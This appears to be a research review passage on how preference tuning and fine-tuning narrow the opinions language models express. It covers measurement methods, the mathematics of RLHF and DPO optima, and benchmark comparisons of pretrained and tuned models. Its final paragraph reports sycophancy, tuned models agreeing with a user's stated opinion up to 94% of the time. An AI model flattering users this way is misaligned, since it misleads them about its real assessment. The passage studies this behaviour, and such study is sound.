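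3. Give the tuned model its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. To get a letter from a model that would normally begin with a disclaimer, write the start of its answer, such as "my answer would be", and read the next token. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, supports prefixes of this kind. A pre-filled answer skips the caveats that a user would see, so collect ordinary replies too. The gap can be large: Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to tell GPT-4 to respond with a single letter, because for most questions none of its five likeliest first tokens was an option letter.

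4. Ask each question with the options in many orders and with several wordings. Four options have only 24 orders, so a researcher can try them all. On a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", it is worth reporting the forward and reverse orders separately, since survey respondents saw the options in sequence. Measure entropy both within each order and after averaging over the orders:

   entropy after averaging = average entropy within an order + entropy due to the order

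The model that always gives option A 80% has an entropy of 0.72 bits in each order and 1 bit after averaging, so 0.28 bits come from the order alone. If a tuned model always chose option A, averaging would make it look as varied as possible, even though it would give every user the same answer for a given order.

5. Record how much probability falls outside the options. Suppose a pretrained model gives "yes" 12%, "no" 18% and other tokens 70%. Rescaling turns this into a 40/60 split that rests on less than a third of the model's probability. Santurkar and colleagues considered a share of at least 30% on the options reasonable, and tuned models had notably high shares. Companies may also return only the likeliest tokens. When an option's letter was missing from the list, Santurkar and colleagues gave it the highest probability that it could have had. If several letters are missing, this method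 gives them all the same value and can make the answers look more even than they were.

6. Count refusals separately, and distinguish them from disclaimers and two-sided answers. If a tuned model refuses 90 times out of 100 and says yes in 9 of the other 10 replies, a report of "90% yes" describes only a tenth of what the model did. Give the results with and without the refusals.

7. Elicit opinions from both models by token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated percentages. Start a new conversation for each sample, and draw many more than the five that Lake and colleagues used: 100 samples will miss an opinion with a 5% share less than 1% of the time. The methods can disagree enormously. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a whole distribution produced 35.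 That doesn't show that the 35 had realistic shares.

8. Compare the two models by the same method before giving each its best one. *SimBench* uses token probabilities for pretrained models and stated percentages for tuned ones, which is sensible for finding out how well each can simulate people. But if the tuned model does better under that arrangement, the change of method may be the reason. Calibrating the answers with survey data should also wait until after this comparison, as it could remove the difference that the researcher wants to measure.

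9. Ask for open-ended answers to the kinds of request that users make, and code each answer as for, against, both or neither. GPT-4 agreed with human coders on 99% of Mistral's answers and 100% of GPT-3.5's in the sample that Röttger and colleagues checked. Those answers came from prompts that demanded a clear side, however, and only 5% of them took neither. Balanced answers and rambling text from a pretrained model are harder to code, so people should check a sample from each model.

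10. Compare every result with an even split and with a human split-sample baseline. For the latter, divide the survey respondents at random into two halves and measure the distance between their answers. Two halves of the same population differ only by chance, so this shows how small a distance the survey can detect. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, 1,000 respondents give halves that differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average. With 50 respondents, the average difference is about 11 points, and a model 10 points away from that group might match it perfectly.

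The last step depends on having enough people in each group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gave its models only about 100 respondents' profiles per question, but estimated the human answers from the full survey datasets. This keeps the human estimates stable without requiring thousands of model calls. If a group is too small even in the full survey, the researcher can combine it with a similar group or leave it out of the ranking.

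## Whether the training objective itself narrows opinions

Careful testing can show that a tuned model gives a narrower range of answers than its pretrained version, but not why. The cause might be the data, for example if the raters mostly agreed with each other, or it might be the objective, the quantity that training is designed to maximise. Recruiting perfectly representative raters would fix the data but leave the objective unchanged. The mathematics of RLHF is simple enough to work out what an ideally trained model would do when raters disagree.

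### From raters' votes to a model's answers

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the rewards of two answers into the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

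RLHF then looks for the distribution of answers, π, that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the copy from which preference tuning starts, which is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the tuned model's own answers, which is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the penalty's strength for moving away from the reference. Most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It is meant to keep training from increasing the reward until the model's output turns into nonsense.

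The optimum has an exact formula:

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to one. To prove that π* is the optimum, Xiao and colleagues rewrite the objective as −β × KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant. KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. DPO has the same optimum. Raheja and Pochhi derive DPO by solving the formula for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z cancels.

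With only two answers, the formula reduces to a rule about odds:

odds after tuning = odds before tuning × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

When β is 0.1, tuning raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The table shows the rule applied to two reference models, one that gives A 60% of the time and one that gives it 40%. In both cases, 60% of raters prefer A.

| β | Starting from 60/40 | Entropy (bits) | Starting from 40/60 | Entropy (bits) |
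|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60/40 | 0.97 | 40/60 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 69/31 | 0.89 | 50/50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 77/23 | 0.78 | 60/40 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 99/1 | 0.09 | 97/3 | 0.17 |

For the model that starts at 60/40, the same answer remains the most likely, but the answers become less varied as β falls. They become somewhat less varied even when β is 1, although the model and the raters started with the same 60/40 split. At that setting, tuning multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds, so it counts the same preference twice.

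The model that starts at 40/60, by contrast, gives more varied answers when β is 1. When β is 0.5, its preference reverses but its entropy stays the same, so the change is purely a shift. When β is 0.1, its answers both shift and narrow severely. So the objective doesn't narrow every distribution. It moves the model's answers in the direction set by the raters' votes, by an amount that depends on β.

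Developers tend to choose values of β at which the objective narrows opinions a lot. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. In its example, raters split 80/20 between two answers. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that favours neither answer, the optimal model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Only an exact tie among raters leaves the reference model's split unchanged. If raters prefer A by 51 to 49, the optimal model with the same reference chooses A 60% of the time when β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.01.

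### Whether the penalty causes the narrowing or limits it

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty preserves or reduces diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as a common way to keep some of the original model's diversity, but also cites Wang and colleagues' claim that the penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues also attribute the loss to the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi say that too strong a penalty makes models collapse onto a few answers, but they also show that removing it leads to collapse.

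The formula resolves part of this. A stronger penalty means a larger β, and a larger β leaves the model closer to its reference. If the reference gives varied answers, strengthening the penalty can't make the optimum collapse. Compared with no penalty at all, then, the penalty protects variety. But it doesn't make the model give answers in the raters' proportions, and this is what Slocum and colleagues object to. They split the divergence into two parts:

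KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy(π, π_ref) − entropy(π)

The cross-entropy is high when the tuned model gives answers to which the reference model assigns low probability, so penalising it keeps the text sensible. Subtracting the entropy rewards variety. Because β multiplies both parts, a developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from raters also lowers the reward for variety.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Next-token training minimises forward KL, which averages over the answers in the data, while RLHF uses reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's own answers. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, explains the difference. Under forward KL, the penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that the target sometimes gives. The model therefore has to put some probability on every answer in the target, which is why forward KL is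 called "mass-covering" or "mode-covering". Under reverse KL, an answer that the model never gives adds nothing to the penalty. The model can then settle on one common answer, or mode, with only a limited penalty, so reverse KL is called "mode-seeking".

If a model tuned from the same 60/40 reference drops B entirely, the reverse KL is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 and the average reward rises by 0.16, so dropping B is better than staying at 60/40. With a β of 1, the penalty is 0.51, which exceeds the gain. Forward KL would be infinite for either β.

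*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes a version of the RLHF objective with a forward-KL penalty. In the 60/40 example with β at 0.1, this version gives about 91/9, while the standard objective gives 99/1. With β at 0.01, B's probability is still about 1% under forward KL, but less than one in a hundred million billion under the standard objective. Forward KL thus preserves some probability for a minority answer, but doesn't keep it at 40%. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that replacing KL with another divergence of the same broad family doesn't make a model match its raters.

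Training a model to cover every answer can also slow learning. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL as penalties that keep each training update small. Forward KL prevented damaging updates but made the model too conservative to find high-reward answers, and reverse KL performed better. Forward KL can also train the model directly towards a reward-based target, but that requires sampling from the target, which nobody can do. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates this method on reasoning tasks by comparing the model's probabilities with the target's within small groups of sampled answers.

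The narrowing in the table can occur without mode-seeking, because the optimum is 99/1 and a model that can represent any distribution will match it exactly. Mode-seeking adds to the narrowing when a model can't match its target and has to leave something out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to reverse KL under this condition, in tasks where software marks each answer right or wrong.

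### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" to mean that tuning makes a model virtually disregard minority preferences. A small β can cause this, but they emphasise a reference model that already heavily favours one answer. If 60% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives it only 1% of the time, tuning with a β of 1 raises A to just 1.5%. If the reference model never gave A, no value of β could make the tuned model give it.

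Lowering β to 0.1 would raise A to 37%, much nearer to the raters' 60%. But the same β turned the balanced reference into a 99/1 split. A small β raises answers to which the reference gives little probability, but it also nearly eliminates minority answers where the reference was already balanced, so no single value will match raters on every question.

To get around this, Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty whose optimum reproduces the raters' proportions. They wrote down the condition that such an optimum has to satisfy, which gave them a differential equation, and solved it. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, the only solution is to add the model's entropy to the average reward:

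average reward + entropy(π)

The optimal probabilities are then proportional to e^reward. In the example this gives 60/40, whatever the reference. They call this preference matching.

The reference also keeps the text readable. One model trained without it answered a question by repeating the word "thank". For OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model's text is token by token, rose from about 7 to 2,344. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model has never learned to score them. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers that have at least a certain probability under the reference, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

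They tested this conditional version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared the model's relative probabilities for the pair with those implied by the reward model. The average divergence between them fell by 29% on Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57 with a β of 1, and by 41% on OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68 with a β of 0.1.

These figures measure agreement with a reward model, not with a population. They also don't show that answers became more varied. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 on OPT, while the answers more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues suggest the method may concentrate probability on the answers above the threshold.

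Length may also explain much of the mismatch that the method was meant to correct. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers are far less likely than short ones. If every token had a probability of 0.5, ten extra tokens would make an answer about 1,000 times less likely. Two answers that raters like equally could therefore have very different probabilities in the reference model, even if the model had no bias toward either opinion. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's relative probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, and they suspect length is one reason. The experiments therefore support their mathematics better than they support the claim that tuning makes minority opinions disappear.

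Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but weight the penalty's entropy and cross-entropy terms separately, a method they call Soft Preference Learning. With a weight of 1 on entropy and 0.1 on cross-entropy, the 60/40 example comes out at 61/39. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) presents a related formula that flattens the reference model's probabilities, giving relatively more weight to answers that model rarely produced.

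Researchers trained versions of Mistral 7B on the same comparisons with DPO and with their own method, Soft Preference Learning. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. Raising its sampling temperature added variety but also produced strings that weren't words. Soft Preference Learning increased variety with much less damage to the text. Since the two methods used the same data but different objectives, this is fairly direct evidence that the objective affects variety in stories, though the experiment didn't test political opinions.

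Full proportionality did not work well, however. The best results came from settings between DPO and an entropy weight of 1. One tested setting weights entropy twice as heavily as cross-entropy, which would bring the example's 99/1 back only to 90/10.

Noise in the votes may be one reason. The training data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time. Slocum and colleagues cite research suggesting that much of this disagreement was random. If 20% of raters choose the worse answer because they misread it, a model that matched them would give the worse answer 20% of the time. Exaggerating the majority's preference would then correct errors. But the votes don't show whether the minority was careless or sincerely disagreed, so the objective treats both cases alike.

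### One reward for raters who disagree

So far the reward has accurately reflected a split vote among raters. But a single reward model also has to combine the preferences of raters who want different things for different reasons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, such as the rater's income, mood or politics, or the instructions the rater received.

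Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. If 80% prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, the reward model scores that answer higher. For the other 20%, the missing information may decide whether they can afford college. Suppose leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to each well-off student and including it is worth 20 to each poorer one. Including it is then worth an average of 4 points per user, and leaving it out is worth 0.8. The comparisons record which answer each user preferred but not how strongly, and the formula turns the 80/20 split into a model that is almost certain to leave the grant out.

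Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters are equally likely to compare any pair of answers. Borda count doesn't always favour the majority's first choice. Suppose 100 raters compare three answers about compulsory voting: one in favour, one against and a balanced summary. Of these raters, 51 rank the answer in favour first, the summary second and the answer against last. The other 49 rank the summary first, the answer against second and the answer in favour last. The answer in favour wins 51% of its comparisons and the summary wins 74.5%, so the summary gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the answer in favour. A reward model can therefore favour an answer that nearly everyone finds acceptable, and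 tuning then makes the language model give that answer almost every time.

Borda count's ranking matches average benefit in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every answer. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. They add that ignoring the intensity of preferences can be useful, because catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, since a dishonest vote against a strong rival can help their favourite.

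Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. When they used only one group's judgements, differences between the answers explained 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores, depending on the group. When they combined the two groups' judgements and hid the raters' instructions, the figure fell to 53%. The method can therefore flag answers that raters judged by different standards, but developers still have to decide what to do about them.

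This problem is separate from preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues show that standard RLHF fails to match raters' preferences even when the reward model is perfect. Conversely, a model trained with preference matching would reproduce the Pell Grant vote and withhold the information from most students who need it.

### Distortion as lost benefit

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a tuning method can lose. They use "distortion" in its sense from voting theory, not to mean a change in a model's opinions. It is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility that any permitted model could give users to the average utility that the tuned model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

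The two senses can conflict. Suppose 60% of users get 1 unit of utility from answer A and nothing from B, and the other 40% get the reverse. A model that always gives A delivers an average of 0.60 units per user. A model that matches the population, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, delivers only 0.52, because it gives users the answer they don't want 48% of the time instead of 40%. Complete narrowing therefore maximizes average utility in this case.

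Gölz and colleagues assume that each user's utilities run from 0 to 1 and that each user chooses between answers by their own Bradley-Terry rule. Their bounds depend on how sharply choices respond to differences in utility, written here as s because their symbol, β, is also used for the unrelated penalty. For large s, no method can guarantee a distortion much below s/2 when each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers. At an s of 5, a user who gets full utility from one answer and none from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The lower bound is still about 2.5, so some populations would get only about 39% of the possible utility.

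The loss occurs because votes reflect strength of feeling only up to a point. A small group that cares intensely about one answer can cancel out a large group that slightly prefers another, so every comparison comes out at 50/50. The data then don't show which answer would do the most good.

Without a limit on how far the model can move from its reference, RLHF's distortion at an s of 5 is above 2.5 and at most 6.4. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially as s rises. In the example behind this result, most comparisons involve a popular answer C, and few compare A with B directly. The reward model fits the comparisons with C but ranks A and B in the wrong order. The reference almost never gives C, and the tuned model has to stay close to the reference, so it is left to choose between A and B using the wrong ranking.

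An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does much better. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote, and it achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with or without the limit. But it can still narrow opinions. If people split 60/40 between two answers and there is no limit, it always gives the majority's answer.

These results are worst cases, not measurements of real models. The exponential result also assumes that raters compare answers quite different from those the reference model usually gives. In the standard procedure Xiao and colleagues describe, the reference model generates the answers that raters compare. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do that badly under this procedure.

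### From the formula to trained models

The worked examples treat a vote for A as a vote for the opinion in A, but raters are usually asked to judge something else. For HH-RLHF, they judged which reply was more helpful and honest, or which was less harmful. Someone who opposes compulsory voting may still prefer a clear argument for it to a muddled argument against it. If raters ignored opinions and the answers were equally well written, the reward gap between opinions would be zero, and the optimum would keep the reference model's split of opinions at any β.

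Even when raters judge only quality, preference tuning can remove opinions. Suppose a reference model gives a verdict for compulsory voting 45% of the time, a verdict against 45% of the time and a balanced summary 10% of the time. Raters are indifferent between the verdicts, but 70% think the summary is more helpful than either. With a β of 0.1, tuning raises the summary's probability to 99.8% and nearly eliminates both verdicts, although no rater voted against either opinion. This would reduce distributional pluralism but not Overton pluralism. Raters' politics may also affect how they judge quality, in which case it matters who the raters are.

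The reward model may also exaggerate or understate the raters' preferences. If it gave a reward gap of 0.04 instead of 0.41, training with a β of 0.1 from an evenly split reference model would approximately reproduce the raters' proportions. Xiao and colleagues accept that β can correct the reward model's errors in this way and that its biasing effect would then be fairly minor. A β of 0.1 therefore does not prove that training has raised the raters' proportions to the tenth power.

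Training seldom reaches the optimum either. The proofs assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one, but developers stop early, partly to avoid over-optimising the reward. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but point out that training still moves the model towards a biased target. Their results suggest that training can stop far from the optimum. When they cut β from 1 to 0.1 in standard RLHF, the entropy of Llama's answers fell only from 1.05 to 0.92, and OPT's hardly changed. They measured entropy in wording, which can't rule out a larger loss of opinions, but the drop is much smaller than the one in the table.

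DPO can narrow a model's opinions by overfitting to the preference data. Raheja and Pochhi note that its penalty for drifting from the original model holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the model during training, which makes overfitting easier. Suppose a pair of answers, A and B, has a single rating, in favour of A. That rating alone implies that everybody prefers A, so DPO can keep raising A's probability relative to B's without limit. A model that memorised such ratings could favour one answer in each pair almost exclusively, even if the public is split 60/40.

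Finally, supervised fine-tuning can also narrow a model, as it did with Tulu on survey questions, even though it has no reward and no reverse-KL penalty. Its objective is mass-covering, but it covers only the developer's examples, so if those mostly give the same answer, the model will tend to as well. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's split between two answers from 60/40 to 95/5, and raters have no preference between the two answers. Preference tuning would leave the split at 95/5, and its penalty would discourage a return to 60/40. The finished model would appear to show preference collapse, even though supervised fine-tuning had caused the narrowing.

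## How much variety is lost, and on which questions

The mathematics leaves open how much real training narrows a model's opinions. Comparisons between pretrained models and their tuned versions give some idea.

*SimBench* tests 45 models, including 13 such pairs. Its 20 datasets include opinion polls, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and personality questionnaires. Each model predicts what share of a group of people chose each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the prediction was no closer to people's answers than an even split across the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was roughly 40% smaller than an even split's. The best pretrained model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

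### Consensus and disagreement

The researchers grouped the questions by normalized entropy, from near-consensus to near-even disagreement, and calculated how many points tuning added in each group. Tuning added as many as 40 points where people agreed most. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, fell to zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that.

A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 0.8 when people split about 76 to 24, and a four-option question has an entropy of 0.82 when they split 50/30/15/5. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97, so closely contested political questions fall in the range where tuning tends to make predictions worse.

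The gain from tuning fell almost linearly as disagreement rose, with a correlation of −0.942 between averages over groups of questions. Averaging hides the differences between individual questions. Entropy, dataset and model together explained only about 17% of the variation in error from question to question.

Part of the pattern would appear even if pretrained models had no information about people, because an even split across the answers is most accurate where people disagree most. Some pretrained models are fairly close to an even split, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which scored only 1.2 before tuning. The losses on divided questions are therefore better evidence that tuned models understate disagreement than that pretrained models can match opinions to the people who hold them.

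The effect of tuning also varied with model size. Of the 13 models listed both with and without tuning in the full results, seven scored higher after tuning. Every model with at least 14 billion parameters improved, and every model with 8 billion or fewer got worse. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6, while OLMo 2 7B fell from 2.6 to −21.4, much worse than an even split would score.

### What the two ways of reading the models do to the result

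*SimBench* used token probabilities for the pretrained models and stated percentages for the tuned ones, so each gain or loss may partly reflect the change of method. Every tuned model it also tested with token probabilities did much worse that way, and many scored far below zero. If *SimBench* had used token probabilities throughout, tuning would probably have looked harmful on many more questions, and the turning point would have come well before 0.8.

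The same problem affects the researchers' attempt to explain the gains. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's predictions, and a part that doesn't. Tuning lowered normalized entropy by about 0.11, and they estimated that each full unit of entropy raised scores by 15.6 points, so the lost entropy lowered scores by 1.74 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, for an average net gain of 4.72.

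The researchers think the 6.46 points probably come from better instruction-following. But that figure includes the effects of all differences between the two versions other than entropy, including the switch to stated percentages. The analysis also assumes that entropy has the same effect on every question, even though extra spread should help on divided questions and hurt where people agree. It is plausible that there are two opposing effects, but the estimates of their sizes deserve little weight.

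### Conspiracy theories and manipulation

Even the best models, all of them tuned, did very badly on questionnaires about conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellianism, a personality trait that involves manipulating others. Their answers were often further from people's answers than an even split across the options would have been.

*SimBench* suggests that safety training discourages models from simulating people with such beliefs and traits. That would be a loss of opinions people really hold. The models may instead predict these datasets badly for reasons that have little to do with safety. They were also very poor at predicting how people rated jokes, which developers have less reason to suppress. And GPT-4.1 scored 61.9, far above its average, on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so tuning doesn't always prevent a model from estimating support for views its developer would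 not want it to promote.

Scores for pretrained models on the same questionnaires would help to separate these explanations, but the breakdown by dataset covers only the top five models. Either way, the usual defence of tuning doesn't justify the errors. A developer may reasonably want an assistant not to endorse conspiracy theories, but the task in *SimBench* was to estimate how many people believe them, which an assistant can do accurately without endorsing them.

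### Facts, numbers and phrasing

Other matched comparisons also show large losses of variety on tasks that don't involve opinions. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled repeated replies to 200 factual questions from the pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, then sorted them into clusters by the word pairs they shared. The pretrained model's replies formed an average of 9.26 clusters per question, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. On 28.5% of the questions, all the tuned model's replies fell into one cluster, compared with 1.0% for the pretrained model.

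The questions came from *TruthfulQA*, so most of them have a correct answer, and a good assistant should repeat it. But a tuned model may repeat a wrong answer just as consistently, which hides its uncertainty from anyone who checks by asking again. The loss of variety also differed greatly between models. The answers all fell into a single cluster on 5.5% of questions for a tuned Llama model and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral model.

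Asking for a random number is a cleaner test, because no number is a better answer than another. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* reports that tuning made the choices less evenly spread in all 15 usable pairs. Tuned models almost never chose multiples of ten, while pretrained models chose them about as often as other numbers.

Raters have no obvious reason to prefer 17 to 16, so this narrowing probably didn't happen because a majority of raters outvoted a minority. But an even spread is the right target only if the model is meant to choose at random. People's choices are far from even. In four studies with 1,770 participants, 28.4% picked 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

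Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured narrowing token by token. Their branching factor converts a model's average entropy per token into an effective number of choices, so a branching factor of 4 is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning generally made the branching factor two to five times smaller. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

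This finding concerns phrasing as much as content, because the branching factor doesn't distinguish between a first token that gives the verdict, such as "Yes", and one that doesn't, such as "Sure". The tasks included exam questions, news and stories, but not surveys.

The survey results from Sorensen and colleagues remain a better guide to opinions. The entropy of the models' answers fell by between 17% and 57%, depending on the model pair.

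### Which stage is responsible

The Allen Institute for AI releases a copy of its OLMo and Tülu models after each stage of training, so researchers can study supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning separately. The table gives *SimBench* scores for three sizes of OLMo 2.

| Size | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
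| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Scores fell after supervised fine-tuning at every model size, but *SimBench* also switched from token probabilities to stated percentages at that stage. The later columns all use stated percentages, so comparing them is fairer. DPO lowered the smallest model's score and raised the scores of the two larger models, one of them by 30 points. Preference tuning can therefore improve a model's estimates of how people disagree, whatever it does to the model's own opinions.

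The effect also depends on the survey. According to *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, post-training moved OLMo 2 7B closer to people's answers on the World Values Survey but further from them on OpinionQA and another international survey. The researchers suspect that the training data resembles some populations more than others.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracks the variety of free-form replies in three versions of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and used another model to measure how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each training stage as a share of the pretrained model's variety.

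| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different points. Think learned to imitate examples from only two other models, which removed so much variety that DPO had little left to remove. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety until DPO. Its fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and restored some of the lost variety, so imitation doesn't always narrow a model further.

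RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but its variants solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On tasks like these, some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. The researchers estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one programming test but 83% on a test of following instructions. Nobody can make the same calculation for questions about abortion or taxes, which have no agreed correct answers.

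On PRISM, a collection of conversations partly about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78% of its variety. Its replies still tended to contradict each other, as measured by a model that checks whether one statement follows from another. The researchers can't tell whether these contradictions reflected different opinions or just inconsistency. Instruct's replies lost this tendency, which suggests that they converged in position as well as phrasing.

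In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) directly measured the positions models took on 550 PRISM questions covering 11 topics. They had GPT-4o judge whether each reply supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral. They trained the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models themselves and tested them throughout training.

Supervised fine-tuning quickly moved the models' positions toward those in the training data. WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, was 72% neutral on the relevant topics. Training a small Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, was 67% supportive. Training the same model on it raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15 and hardly changed the probability of a neutral one.

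Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-tuning methods with two widely used datasets. They report that the models' positions barely moved, but their own figures vary. On climate change, the SimPO method raised support by 0.27, and PPO, a common form of RLHF, raised it by 0.20. Most of the other changes were smaller.

They attribute the small effects to the comparison data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in style. To test this, they made new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answer was marked as better, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. Preference tuning can therefore change a model's opinions a great deal, but it needs data that rewards particular opinions and a method that allows large changes.

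These results are average positions on a topic, so they are better evidence about whether tuning shifts a model's opinions than about whether it narrows their range. A model that always supports the same half of the proposals on immigration and always opposes the other half would get the same average as one that is undecided about all of them.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026) comes closer to measuring what happens to a minority. Liu, Xu and colleagues chose OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three pretrained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% of each. A model that copied the mixture would side with Democrats 70% of the time if 70% of its training examples were Democratic.

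All five training sequences the researchers tried exaggerated the larger group's share on questions that the training had covered. Even supervised fine-tuning alone did this, though in theory it should reproduce the mixture. They found the same pattern when they used the models' full answer distributions, so it wasn't just a result of counting only each model's top answer, which would turn a 70/30 split into 100/0. The exaggeration remained strong when DPO was added last, and it was weakest in the sequences that ended in reinforcement learning.

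Supervised fine-tuning also undid an existing lean more easily than DPO did. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning had made a model one-sided, a second round on a balanced mixture brought it back to the middle, but DPO on the same mixture left it close to where it started. Rebalancing a strongly Democratic model with DPO took a clear majority of Republican answers.

Supervised fine-tuning also appears to reduce variety in word choice. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers of OLMo and Tülu checkpoints with those of 105 other models. Most of the convergence on common answers had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and reinforcement learning changed little. The pretrained models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, so fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing preferences. Part of the measured change comes from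 the models learning to answer questions at all.

Other evidence points to DPO. In Zephyr, a family of Mistral-based models, Liu found that average token entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.776 after DPO, so DPO accounted for about 70% of the drop. In the same test on Tülu 3, almost no questions produced replies that were all alike, so Liu concluded that the severity of the loss of variety depends on the training recipe.

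The measured effect of tuning can depend greatly on the test, as it does for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with an opinion the user has stated. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), OLMo 3 7B sided with the user 72% of the time before tuning, 80% after supervised fine-tuning, 82% after DPO and 94% after reinforcement learning, so the last stage had the largest effect. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement in the same model more than doubled at DPO and then persisted. Neither result measures narrowing, because a model that agrees with everybody gives different opinions to different users, even if it gives each user the same opinion every time.

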